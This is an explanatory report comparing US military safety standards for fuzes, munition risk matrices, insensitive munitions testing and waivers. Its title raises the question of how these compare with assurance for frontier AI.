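# Safety Standards for Conventional Munitions, Autonomous Weapons and Nuclear Weapons, and Where Frontier AI Belongs

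## What does it mean to grade the assurance of a weapon?

American rules limit how often a weapon may go off unintentionally. For the fuze of an ordinary shell or missile, the limit is about one failure in a million. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the nuclear stockpile, gives the limit for a nuclear warhead in normal conditions as one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The greater harm of a nuclear accident does not by itself explain why the ratio should be a thousand rather than ten or ten million. Nor does it explain why the same department sets no figure for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

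The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, fields all of these weapons, and the Department of Energy designs and builds the nuclear warheads. The two departments have written quite different rules about how much proof a weapon needs and who may judge it. Developers and regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, must now make the same decisions with far less experience.

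### Terms

A fuze is the part of a munition that keeps it safe until launch, then arms it and sets it off. Arming makes the munition able to detonate as designed. A fuze that arms too early can kill the people handling the weapon, while one that never arms produces a dud. Engineers treat early arming as a safety problem and a dud as a reliability problem. The Department of Defense also separates the two for warheads, where reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as designed and safety concerns the ways it can fail.

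For nuclear weapons, officials use the term "surety" for the combination of safety, security and use control. Use control means measures that allow authorized use of a weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. Surety therefore covers theft, sabotage and deliberate misuse as well as safety risks such as crashes and fires.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence someone else can check, that a system will not fail in a specified harmful way. A manufacturer's private conviction does not count, however well founded, and neither does a general impression that a weapon is "safe" when nobody has named the failure. Grading assurance means requiring more evidence, more safeguards or more senior approval as the possible harm grows. Each level of the scale, called a tier, has a failure limit, required evidence, people who review that evidence, and rules for exceptions. The usual exception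 is a waiver, which is formal permission to field something that does not meet a requirement.

### Failure rates, evidence and signatures

It helps to separate how rare a failure must be, how strong the evidence must be, and who may accept the remaining risk, because a tier can be strict on one and loose on another.

Rarity is the easiest to write down and the easiest to misread. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center in Tennessee, warns its analysts that a hazard probability means nothing without a stated exposure period, which may be hours, events or a service life. For example, the limit for a warhead is one in a billion over its lifetime, but one in a million per accident if it is caught in a crash or a fire. The fuze limit is also one in a million, but it uses a different unit of exposure.

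Two programs can make the same one-in-a-million claim on different evidence. One might have thousands of tests and an outside review, the other only an engineer's estimate. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that builders of aircraft controls and similar systems prepare an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top-level safety claim to the evidence for it. How independent the checkers must be from the builders depends on how critical the system is. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques cannot provide it.

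They trace accidents of modern aircraft to flawed safety requirements, where someone had missed or misjudged a hazard, and attribute none to a failure to meet those requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes that involved the MCAS flight-control software, nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A very low failure rate for the listed hazards therefore gives no protection against one that nobody listed.

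Some risk always remains, and an institution has to decide whether an engineer, a program manager or a cabinet officer may accept it. Requiring a more senior person to sign changes who must be told about that risk and who answers for the decision afterward, but it doesn't change the weapon.

### Risk as probability times consequence

The usual way to decide how much stricter a tier should be is to measure risk as probability times consequence. Suppose that, over the life of an item, one hazard has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing two people and another has a one-in-100-million chance of killing 2,000. Each comes to 0.00002 expected deaths. An accident that would be a thousand times worse must therefore be a thousand times less likely to carry the same risk. Many people would still fear the larger disaster more, and multiplying probability by consequence does not account for that preference.

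The Air Force's test center defines risk as the "product" of a mishap's severity and probability. Under DoD's looser general definition, risk is "a combination of the severity of the mishap and the probability" of its occurring. That definition doesn't specify how to combine the two, so DoD uses a grid.

### The general method: MIL-STD-882E

The grid appears in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also called MIL-STD-882E, which covers all kinds of hardware and software from design to disposal. Engineers list the hazards, rate each one, choose ways to reduce it, verify that the reductions work, and get formal acceptance of the remaining risk. They record all of this in a tracking system that the government can access, and they keep managing the risks after the system enters service.

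Rating a hazard starts with the worst harm it could credibly cause. Any one of the harms listed in a row is enough to place the hazard in that row, and a parallel scale covers environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
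| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workday | Under $100,000 |

The engineers then choose a probability level, and the two ratings together give a risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
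| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot achieve it. Most of the figures in the left-hand column come from an appendix of guidance, and a program may use others if it documents them. In the binding text, however, Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Where no good data exist, engineers use verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item."

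If a shell could explode in the gun and kill a loader, the severity is Catastrophic, however unlikely the explosion is. If the chance is one in 10,000 over the shell's life, the hazard is Remote and the risk is Serious. A better design that brings the chance below one in a million lowers the risk to Medium, and only removing the hazard can lower it further.

The Department of Defense also ranks the ways to reduce a hazard's risk. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to make a mishap rarer or milder, adding safety devices, and adding warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and a program should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. According to the Arnold center, people make errors in safety-critical work at rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10, so when a hazard control depends on human action, the center's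 analysts may not rate the resulting mishap any rarer than Occasional.

For software, DoD instead grades the work that goes into the evidence. Engineers rate each software function by the severity of the harm it could cause and by how much control the software has, including its degree of autonomy. This initial rating does not use a probability of failure, and it sets the "level of rigor," meaning how much analysis and testing the function must undergo. If the evidence turns out to be thin, the program should count the gap as risk.

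Higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defense systems, the acquisition executive of the military department accepts High risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. A representative of the system's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list with entries up to late August 2026, lists no changes to the instruction since 2020.

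The rank required to accept a risk differs in other settings. At the Arnold center, the commander can accept High risks to the center's own systems without consulting anyone outside, but must notify higher safety offices within five working days. A squadron commander or director can accept what the general standard rates as Medium. The center's operating equipment must have either a hazard analysis or a waiver explaining why it has none. Unlike a risk acceptance, which is based on an assessment, this kind of waiver excuses the assessment.

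None of this sets a maximum level of risk. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation," and it tells programs to reduce risk within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. A program can field a weapon with a High risk if a senior enough official agrees. The warhead limit, by contrast, is a requirement that the design has to meet.

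### Has a Revision F replaced it?

The 2012 text remains the basis of current practice, though DoD has been working on a successor. Slides from a 2023 National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference describe a plan for a technical group to collect the standard's gaps and then submit a first draft of MIL-STD-882F to a joint working group of the services. By 2024, according to other NDIA slides, the group had identified 62 gaps and scheduled six review meetings for August to October. Revision F still needed a recommendation from the working group and approval by the Defense Standardization Council before publication.

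There is no sign that it has appeared. A commercial catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), Revision E with Change 1, as the current version. The Arnold center's rules, dated 1 May 2026, still cite that version and refer to the same four risk levels.

### Where the scale stops

The top severity category begins at a single death, so an accident that kills one loader and one that destroys a city are both Catastrophic. Similarly, every probability below one in a million counts as Improbable, so a one-in-a-billion requirement has no category of its own.

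The two hazards from the earlier example show the effect. The one-in-100,000 chance of killing two people is Catastrophic and Remote, so the risk is Serious and goes to a program executive officer. The one-in-100-million chance of killing 2,000 has the same expected deaths, but it is Catastrophic and Improbable, so the risk is Medium and stays with the program manager. A one-in-two-million chance of killing 200,000 people would also be Medium, although its expected deaths are 0.1, or 5,000 times the figure for either of the other hazards. Read literally, the grid would let a program manager accept that risk too.

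For most equipment this matters little, since few mishaps with a truck or a rifle could kill more than a handful of people. The Department of the Air Force also tells its analysts that the risk matrix does not follow a logarithmic scale on both axes, so a step down in severity is not equivalent to a step down in probability. The matrix is a tool for sorting hazards and sending them to the right officials. A program can seek approval for a tailored version, which a service might use to add steps at the top and bottom, but any alternative must derive from the standard tables.

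The method has another limitation for nuclear weapons. The 882E definition of a mishap covers only unintentional death, injury or damage, so it excludes a deliberate, unauthorized launch. Preventing such a launch is a large part of surety.

Both difficulties are reasons to ask whether nuclear weapons need their own rules, and the Department of Energy's stated reasons for having such rules cover both. The department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved that August, requires special safety, security and use control consideration for nuclear explosives because of the "potentially unacceptable consequences of an accident or unauthorized act." An earlier version, *DOE O 452.1A* (1997), barred a "graded approach" to its requirements unless it was part of a safety management program the department had approved.

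## What must a conventional fuze show before it is fielded?

Unlike the general method, DoD's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, sets maximum failure rates and fixes parts of the design. The current edition is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), which *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) revalidated. Public copies are of the older *MIL-STD-1316E* (July 1998), but its failure limits still apply. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing from the Army's fuze division, lists the same limits under Revision F.

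### From the storeroom to a safe distance

The main charge of a warhead is hard to set off, so a fuze starts the explosion with something more sensitive. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, explains how Navy engineers at China Lake, California, do this with a series of charges called the explosive train. A detonator containing a sensitive explosive such as lead azide sets off a small intermediate charge, which sets off the next one, and so on up to the main charge. Heat, shock or static electricity could fire the detonator by accident, so a safety and arming device keeps a barrier between the detonator and the rest of the train to prevent an accidental firing from setting off the warhead.

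In a typical artillery shell, two locks hold the barrier. The acceleration of firing, called setback, releases one lock, and the shell's spin releases the other. A delay mechanism then moves the barrier aside, slowly enough for the shell to get clear of the gun. The fuze counts as armed before the path is fully open. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) quotes the Revision F definition, under which a fuze with a barrier is armed once a detonation would get past the barrier in 0.5 percent of cases, at 95 percent confidence.

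The distance at which arming becomes acceptable depends on how the munition's fragments fly. According to *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, a 2011 briefing by Janow, the board's chairman, the Army defines the safe separation distance as the distance at which the launch crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin.

If a fuze arms too early, a single stray signal could detonate the warhead. Fowler notes that an accidental detonation in a ship's magazine could kill sailors or sink the ship. Some missiles send firing pulses to the fuze immediately after launch, so a fuze that had already armed would detonate the warhead beside the launcher. Fowler therefore counts any unintended arming as a safety failure, even if nothing explodes.

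### The design rules

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and according to Redington their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent conditions for arming, and MIL-STD-1316 keeps this rule. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical condition, such as acceleration, spin or air pressure. At least one must respond to something that happens after the munition has started to move.

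Designers look for conditions that the fuze will never meet in a truck or a warehouse. They also need to decide whether two conditions are independent. *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices* (Sauerlaender, 2001) treats a shell's spin and its acceleration as independent, although the same shot produces both. Acceleration and velocity are not independent, because velocity results directly from acceleration. Janow adds that the Army board would reject two physically separate locks that both open on setback, with an exception for some multistage rockets. Fuzes are harder to design for bombs than for guided missiles, because a falling bomb meets fewer conditions that occur only after release.

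Fowler reports that the Navy had put more than 175,000 devices of its Mark Series into service since 1957 without a safety failure. All of them used launch acceleration as an arming condition. This record strongly supports the approach, but 175,000 devices are far too few to establish a failure rate of one in a million.

The second rule is that no single fault may arm the fuze. Fowler gives the example of a barrier that a spring constantly pulls toward the armed position, with only one solenoid lock holding it back. If the lock releases, the fuze arms. An electronic fuze with a single switch between its power supply and its firing capacitor has the same weakness, because a short circuit in the switch would charge the capacitor. Fowler advises designers to eliminate such a fault and would tolerate it only if its probability were below one in a million, which is very hard to demonstrate for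 one part.

Two safety features are no better than one if the same event defeats both. Fowler describes an electronic fuze that receives two arming signals, one for the intent to launch and one for the missile's first maneuver, each as a steady voltage. A stray 28 volts from the missile's power line could reach both inputs and be mistaken for both signals. High temperature could also make two transistors fail together. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) presented a draft rule that at least two safety features be designed to minimize such common-cause failures. The final Revision F added a definition of common-cause failure.

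An electronic fuze may omit the barrier if every explosive in the train is an insensitive type. Its initiator then fires only on a sharp pulse from a capacitor charged to high voltage. The fuze is safe while the capacitor is uncharged, so switches that prevent charging replace the barrier. The initiator must not fire below 500 volts. Janow, who traced that number through the old editions, believes it was simply the lowest voltage everyone present could agree on.

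By 2011 the Army board, following the corresponding NATO standard, required two static switches and one dynamic switch. A static switch stays open or closed, and failing closed is one of its two main failure modes. A dynamic switch must keep operating for energy to pass, so if it sticks in either position, the capacitor stays uncharged.

The dynamic switch is an example of fail-safe design, meaning that the fuze should become a dud when a part breaks. The same thinking applies after a munition fails to explode. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, an electrically fired fuze must lose its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure or the end of its arming life. Janow's 2012 draft replaced the 30 minutes with a period "as short as practical." Fuzes must also have features that help bomb-disposal teams make them safe.

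Fail-safe design can reduce reliability. Fowler gives a reliability requirement of up to 99.5 percent, which allows one dud in 200. That is 5,000 times the rate the military allows for safety failures before launch.

### Why the limits loosen after launch

The limits apply to each fuze and run from manufacture to safe separation, or to the point where friendly forces no longer need protection.

| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended detonation |
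|---|---|---|
| Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From tube exit to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

For munitions without a launch tube, the period in the last row begins when the arming sequence starts. Revision F kept all these figures, though its foreword mentions "additional evaluation" of the failure rate.

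The limit on arming loosens by a factor of a thousand because a launch is meant to remove the safety features. Both features hold in storage, but once firing has released one, the other must prevent arming alone, and Fowler expects a single feature to fail about one time in a thousand. A fuze that arms early at this stage usually still needs a firing signal before anything explodes. While the shell is still in the barrel, next to the crew, the limit on detonation stays at one in a million.

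A part's chance of failing also depends on how long it spends in each phase. Sauerlaender calculates the failure risk of a part that spends 20 years in ground storage and two minutes in launch and flight. Storage accounts for 53 percent of the total chance of failure if the part is very reliable but sensitive to stress, and 92 percent if it is less reliable but more tolerant of stress. Launch and flight contribute at most 0.05 percent in either case. The strictest limit therefore applies for nearly all of the fuze's life and protects everyone who stores, ships or loads it.

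A shell can also endanger people under its path. On October 18, 2025, Marines at Camp Pendleton in California fired a 155-millimeter shell over Interstate 5, and it burst in midair and dropped fragments on a highway patrol vehicle. Investigators thought the likely cause was a malfunction of the electronic time fuze, 10News reported in *Rare malfunction caused shrapnel incident at Camp Pendleton in October*. They called the malfunction "highly improbable," according to KPBS's *'One in a million' defect led to October I-5 artillery explosion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had "no definitive answer" to what set this shell apart from thousands before it, but that they listed the spacing of the guns and stray electromagnetic energy as possible factors.

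A shell that bursts in midflight may already have armed as designed, in which case the limits on early arming would not apply. Redington lists overhead safety among the concerns of a different body, the System Safety Review Board.

### Two features at one in a thousand

A failure rate of one in a million is hard to test for, so designers split the requirement between two features. If each fails once in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Fowler and Sauerlaender both recommend this approach because engineers can feasibly demonstrate a rate of one in a thousand.

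Among 100 million such fuzes, the first feature fails in 100,000. If the second feature is independent, it also fails in one in a thousand of those, which leaves 100 fuzes with no protection.

Suppose that 1 percent of each feature's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as overheating. Of the 100,000 fuzes in which the first feature fails, the second fails from the same cause in 1,000 and by coincidence in about 98 more. Both features therefore fail in about 1,100 fuzes, or 11 in a million, which is 11 times the limit.

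Better parts help less when the features share a cause of failure. Two features that each fail once in 10,000 would both fail once in 100 million if they were independent, but just over once in a million if the shared cause still accounted for 1 percent of each feature's failures. The 1,000 fuzes would still fail with a third feature if the shared cause defeated that one too. In the original design, the shared cause would have to account for no more than one in 10,000 of each feature's failures to add a tenth or less to the total.

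Conservative estimates for individual parts do not account for failures with a shared cause. For electronic fuzes, Sauerlaender multiplies failure rates by a safety factor of five, so if three independent switches each fail twice in a thousand, the estimated probability that all three fail is (5 × 0.002)³, or one in a million. If 1 percent of the failures came from a cause that closed all three switches, the same calculation would give about one in 10,000. Sauerlaender's checklist therefore includes different technologies for the switches and separate logic for each.

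### The evidence behind the number

To estimate the failure rate, designers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an event such as premature arming and works back to the faults that could cause it. If the event requires several independent faults, they multiply the probabilities of those faults. If any one fault is enough to cause it, they can add the probabilities, provided these are small. Designers must also identify hazards early and study how each part could fail.

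Redington sees the fault tree mainly as a way to show that no single fault can arm the fuze. Its probability estimates should depend on the strength of the design, with little credit for inspection or a good production record. A tree that relies on probabilities below one in a trillion does not serve its main purpose.

Optimistic assumptions can also skew the calculations. Sauerlaender reports that companies facing an expensive redesign sometimes switch to more favorable reliability data or scaling factors, and that experienced reviewers typically notice. The Navy guide tells designers to assume at least 20 years of service, even if the contract specifies ten, and a human error rate of at least one in 100 per action.

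Tests supplement the analysis. Engineers jolt and tumble fuzes, drop them from 1.5 meters, and expose them to salt fog, temperature extremes, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The Navy's development process calls for only 40 to 50 qualification units. Testing that few can reveal a weak design but cannot measure a failure rate of one in a million.

Manufacturing can also introduce faults that nobody foresaw. In one case Fowler describes, a technician hardened a launch latch by mistake and did not report it, and tiny cracks formed. The latch later broke in drop and safety tests, even though the unit had passed every test in the military's standard manual for fuzes.

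### Electronic logic and software

Many newer fuzes use electronic logic to control the release of their safety features. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, no condition that the fuze would survive may erase or alter that logic. Designers must determine how much software contributes to releasing a safety feature. If software directly controls or removes a feature, they must analyze and test that software in detail to make sure that neither a software failure nor a hardware fault acting through the software can defeat the feature.

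Redington, citing the Army board's guidance, says that software and microprocessor logic enter the fault tree with failure probabilities of around 100 percent. A designer can assume that the program will fail, skip analyzing everything beneath it in the tree, and show that the other safety features still keep the total failure probability within the limit. This works only if those features do not depend on the software.

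The Army board also wants software to have as small a role as possible. Janow explains that a missile's guidance computer may pass raw sensor data to the fuze, but if it processes the data first, its software becomes critical to safety and expensive to certify. Fowler writes that a guidance computer that generates the arming signals would itself need a safety failure rate of no more than one in a million, which in most cases costs too much.

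Revision F has a new paragraph on logic devices. Janow's 2012 draft required at least two separate logic devices in electronic fuzes that hold firing energy before launch, and called for designers to isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other functions. The Department of Defense (2012) also has a technical manual on logic devices in safety features. While that manual was under revision, Hughes (2011) warned fuze engineers in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* that any logic device, even one that seems well suited to the job, can be used unsafely.

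### The review boards

Each service has specialists who review the evidence. The Army has the Fuze Safety Review Board, which dates from the late 1960s, and the Air Force has the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. In the Navy, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines designs, and a technical panel specializes in fuzes and ignition systems. When services share a munition, their reviewers meet jointly to consider its fuze. Redington notes that all these reviewers expect to know exactly how a fuze works, so a manufacturer cannot keep part of the design secret from them.

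The Army board includes experts in electronics, software safety, explosives, bomb disposal, human factors and testing. It reviews new fuzes, changes that affect the safety of existing ones, foreign fuzes, and old fuzes in new applications. A project can ask for an initial safety certificate during development. It needs an interim certificate before initial production and a final one before the Army fields the fuze.

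Each certificate covers one configuration in one application. Janow complains that some contractors and DoD staff had led customers to expect automatic approval for certified designs reused elsewhere. The Navy board gets an early courtesy briefing on the chosen concept, and must approve the fuze before operational testing and again before service.

These boards can be overruled. In the Army process that Janow describes, the official who approves a program's move from one phase to the next can let it proceed without a certificate. Janow calls the board a "gatekeeper" but places ultimate responsibility for safety on that official, the program manager and the project team.

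The Army board can also accept a design that departs from the usual principles. Some fuzes for urban combat arm on command, near the point where they burst, so they stay safe while passing over friendly troops. In one such design, a small explosive-driven piston pushes the barrier into the armed position by breaking a tab. This design conflicted with two principles because the tab blocks the barrier but does not lock it, and the piston uses energy stored in the fuze before launch.

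After rigorous tests, including some without the setback lock, the board accepted the design because such pistons had no history of firing without the right signals. Any credible accident would also have required at least two safety features to fail. Janow still asked the conference whether anyone could find a better way.

### Outside the fuze standard

A missile can also endanger its handlers if its motor lights too early, even when the warhead stays safe. DoD's *MIL-STD-1901A* (2002) covers rocket and missile motors. Under this standard, the ignition system must not arm without a valid launch or confirmed intent to launch, have any single-point failure before arming starts, or be susceptible to common-mode failures. The limit before intentional arming is again one in a million.

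*MIL-STD-1316E* does not cover hand grenades, hand-held flares and signals, pyrotechnic countermeasures, manually emplaced explosives or nuclear weapons. A rule based on launch conditions would suit a hand grenade poorly, because a throw produces far less acceleration and spin than a gun. Manually emplaced explosives have their own standard, MIL-STD-1911, and a separate requirement calls for at least two independent safety measures in nuclear weapons.

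## How well must munitions withstand fire and attack, and when are they excused?

Heat from a fire, a bullet, a fragment or another munition exploding nearby can make a warhead's main charge react even when its fuze works perfectly. If the charge detonates, it can set off the munitions stacked beside it, and then the rest of the stack. An insensitive munition is designed to react mildly to such events, for example by burning instead of detonating. DoD's separate rules for insensitive munitions cover only non-nuclear munitions.

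Hayles (2005), in *How Safe Should Our Weapons Be?*, a research paper for the Air War College, describes how large such accidents can be. In July 1944, crews were loading two merchant ships at Port Chicago, California, and the ships and pier held a little over 5,000 tons of munitions. Within six seconds of a first explosion, one ship's whole cargo detonated, and all 320 men on duty died. At Camp Doha, Kuwait, in 1991, a heater fire in one artillery resupply vehicle spread, destroyed more than 150 vehicles and killed three people.

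### The carrier fires

Four fires on aircraft carriers, where fuel, bombs and armed aircraft sit close together, led to the Navy's policy on insensitive munitions. The worst was aboard USS Forrestal off Vietnam on July 29, 1967, when a rocket fired by accident and struck the fuel tank of a parked aircraft. Bombs exploded in the burning fuel while sailors were still fighting the fire. Hayles lists the losses in dollars of the time.

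| Ship | Date | Deaths | Injuries | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Oriskany | October 1966 | 44 | 156 | $11.0 million |
| USS Forrestal | July 1967 | 134 | 161 | $182.1 million |
| USS Enterprise | January 1969 | 28 | 343 | $126.2 million |
| USS Nimitz | May 1981 | 14 | 48 | $78.4 million |

The Navy later estimated that insensitive munitions would have prevented 148 of these deaths (about two-thirds) and 577 of the injuries (about four-fifths), and saved 60 of the 72 aircraft destroyed. These were among the worst accidents on record, so the estimate is a poor guide to the benefit in an ordinary fire.

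Aircraft on land can face the same danger. Hayles describes a crowded airfield where one accident with an ordinary bomb would expose 42 closely parked aircraft. If the munitions passed the insensitivity tests and earned a milder storage classification, the same accident would expose at most four. But such accidents are rare. Hayles counts only one major American munitions mishap between the late 1980s and 2005, at Camp Doha.

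### Six tests and six reactions

Under the test standard MIL-STD-2105, testers heat a munition, shoot it or detonate something beside it, then classify its reaction on a scale of six types, which Hayles describes.

| Type | Reaction | What the explosive does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Detonation | Reacts in the most violent way possible |
| II | Partial detonation | Detonates only in part |
| III | Explosion | Bursts the case under high pressure, with less force than a detonation |
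| IV | Deflagration | Releases pressure without violence, but can burn hard enough to propel the munition |
| V | Burning | Burns away without violence or propulsion |
| VI | No reaction | Does not react |

The *U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions Handbook* (Tomasello, Hayden and colleagues) gives the passing grades for six tests. The test conditions below are the generic ones Hayles lists from the 2003 version of the standard and related NATO agreements.

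| Test | What the munition faces | Worst reaction that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast heating | A liquid-fuel fire lasting at least 30 minutes | Burning |
| Slow heating | A temperature rise of 3.3°C an hour until it reacts | Burning |
| Bullet impact | Up to three 12.7-millimeter rounds | Burning |
| Fragment impact | Up to five fragments, at up to 2,530 meters per second | Burning |
| Neighboring explosion | A similar munition detonating beside it | Explosion |
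| Shaped-charge jet | The fast jet of metal that an antitank warhead produces | Explosion |

The slow test simulates a fire near a stored munition rather than around it. Heating at 3.3°C an hour takes nearly two days to bring a munition from 20°C to 170°C, so the explosive heats all the way through before it reacts. The last two tests allow more severe reactions, but not full or partial detonation, which are the reactions most likely to set off the next munition in a stack.

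The grades have been uniform only since 2010. That February, a memorandum directed all parts of the Department of Defense to use a single set of tests and passing criteria, according to the foreword of the department's *MIL-STD-2105D*. The standard's current edition is Revision E, the U.S. Navy's *Hazard Assessment Tests for Non-Nuclear Munitions* (2022).

A program doesn't always have to run all six tests. It first studies the conditions the munition will face between the factory and its final use or disposal, and it can ask to drop a test that does not apply. A board in each service then scores the munition's reactions.

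Packaging and storage also affect the result. The Air Force's Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), a cruise missile, passed its tests inside its storage container. Large bombs and torpedoes continued to set each other off in ships' magazines after other problems had eased, according to *Navy decision on munitions retrofit to meet the Insensitive Munition requirements*, a chapter of an online history of the Navy's program. Where a ship had room, crews could reduce the danger by storing torpedoes nose to tail.

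### Few samples and no failure rate

These tests destroy expensive hardware, so programs run few of them. The Department of Defense tells programs to combine the insensitivity tests with those for storage classification and basic safety, and to use the "minimum number of samples." *Common Low-cost Insensitive Munitions Explosive to Replace TNT and Comp B* (Rutkowski, Cirincione and Patel, 2010) reports that testers in an Army program to replace TNT ran each test twice whenever possible.

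Two passes are weak evidence of how often the munition would fail. A shell that reacted too violently half the time when a bullet hit it would still pass both tests 25 percent of the time. If it did so one time in ten, it would pass both 81 percent of the time. Fuze designers make up for small samples with analysis, but insensitive munitions have no failure rate to meet, only a pass or fail on each test.

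Fuze rules limit the probability of an accident, while these tests start with a fire or bullet strike and limit how bad the result can be. The general method in MIL-STD-882E gives little credit for a milder result, since it would rate a carrier fire that killed one sailor as Catastrophic, just like one that killed 134.

### The 1995 goal and the first waivers

In May 1984 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral James Watkins, ordered that all Navy munitions be designed to minimize the effects of fire and attack. The first technical instruction set pass criteria much like today's, but *The technical requirements for insensitive munitions*, another chapter of the history, describes them as goals to reach by 1995. A new munition that did not meet these criteria needed approval from a Navy coordinating group before entering service.

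Many of the people who built the weapons objected. One argument, which appears in *Joint service Insensitive Munition policy*, was that the Navy was more likely to lose a ship or a Marine battalion because it lacked the right weapon than because of an accident caused by a "fractional difference in sensitivity." Delay is harmful in war, but the argument depends on the safety gain being small, and the Navy's estimate for the four carrier fires suggests that it can be large.

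The Navy revised the policy in May 1986 and created a formal waiver. *Revision of the Navy Insensitive Munition policy* gives the grounds as lack of technology, prohibitive cost and urgent operational need. The coordinating group attached a technical assessment to each request, a council added an operational one, and a senior board that oversaw ship improvements made the decision. Every waiver had to be reviewed each year to check that the reasons still held. The waiver let programs proceed when no solution existed, and the yearly review was meant to keep them looking for one. According to the same chapter, practically nobody in the weapon program offices believed that the policy would last.

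The requirements were looser for existing munitions. In November 1986, a Navy director explained that the service would modify them only if an effective, affordable fix was available and crews could install it during normal maintenance. By then it was clear that some of the requirements would be very hard or impossible to meet with the technology available.

The Navy missed the 1995 goal. Ten years after the deadline, Hayles reported that JASSM was the only major Air Force or Navy weapon that had passed every test and held full certification, although some smaller items had also qualified.

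### "To the extent practicable"

By then the requirement applied to the whole department. A 1996 DoD regulation required the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to validate waivers for any munition, however small the program. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff leads the council, and the vice chiefs of the services are its other members.

Under *10 U.S.C. § 2389* (OpenJurist), which Congress added in 2001, the Secretary of Defense "shall ensure, to the extent practicable," that insensitive munitions in development or procurement are safe when something unplanned happens to them. The one-sentence section specifies no test, failure rate or deadline, and it does not mention waivers. Read literally, it covers only munitions that are already insensitive, though the Navy applies its policy to all of its munitions.

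The phrase "to the extent practicable" leaves DoD to judge how much safety is feasible, so a munition that fails the tests can still be lawful. In 2004, after the requirement for waivers had produced a backlog, the department's acquisition chief told each service to write a strategic plan for insensitive munitions, signed by its acquisition executive and its comptroller, and let it request one waiver covering many weapons. Hayles argues that these plans in effect determine how much spending counts as practicable.

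The 1986 policy required a case for each exception and a review every year. In the later system that Tomasello and colleagues describe, each munitions office writes a plan that lists everything it buys and how it intends to improve the priority items. When the oversight council approves the plan, it also authorizes the office to buy the noncompliant munitions in it for two years. Only a munition outside every plan needs a separate waiver.

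The newer system did require offices to report test results for each priority munition and say what they would do about the failures. But an office could keep buying a munition that failed as long as the council kept approving its plan.

### How many munitions comply?

The best figures come from *Joint Enhanced Munitions Technology Program Changes and Insensitive Munitions* (Di Stasio, 2019), a Pentagon briefing by the manager of the joint research program. Since fiscal years 2009–10, 33 munitions had become compliant and 111 had improved, though not necessarily enough to pass every test. The services' strategic plans covered 143 munitions in 2009–10 and 80 in 2019–20.

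The drop of 63 is larger than the number of munitions that became compliant, so some must have left the plans for other reasons, such as the end of production. Three times as many munitions improved as became compliant, which suggests partial progress was the usual result. The figures do not include the share of the whole stockpile that passes all six tests.

Other counts look better because they treat an approved exception as compliance. IMEMG's *United States*, a page from a European manufacturers' group, states that most American munitions comply with the NATO policy if exceptions approved by the oversight council are included. That count reflects approvals more than how well the munitions withstand fire and attack.

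### The price of a safer shell

The Army's standard 155-millimeter high-explosive shell, the M795, shows what compliance costs. It holds about 25 pounds of TNT. By 2005 the Army had developed several less sensitive fills for its artillery and mortar rounds, but each suited a different round, and none had achieved full compliance. These fills cost more than $10 a pound, which would have added $200 or more to the price of an M795. Rutkowski and colleagues write that factories able to load all of them would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

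The Army therefore looked for one cheap fill to replace TNT. It started with 23 candidates and tested nine in M795 shells, with a vent added to the plug in the nose. Five met the requirement, which was to do at least as well as TNT against bullets, fragments and slow heating, and better against at least one of the three.

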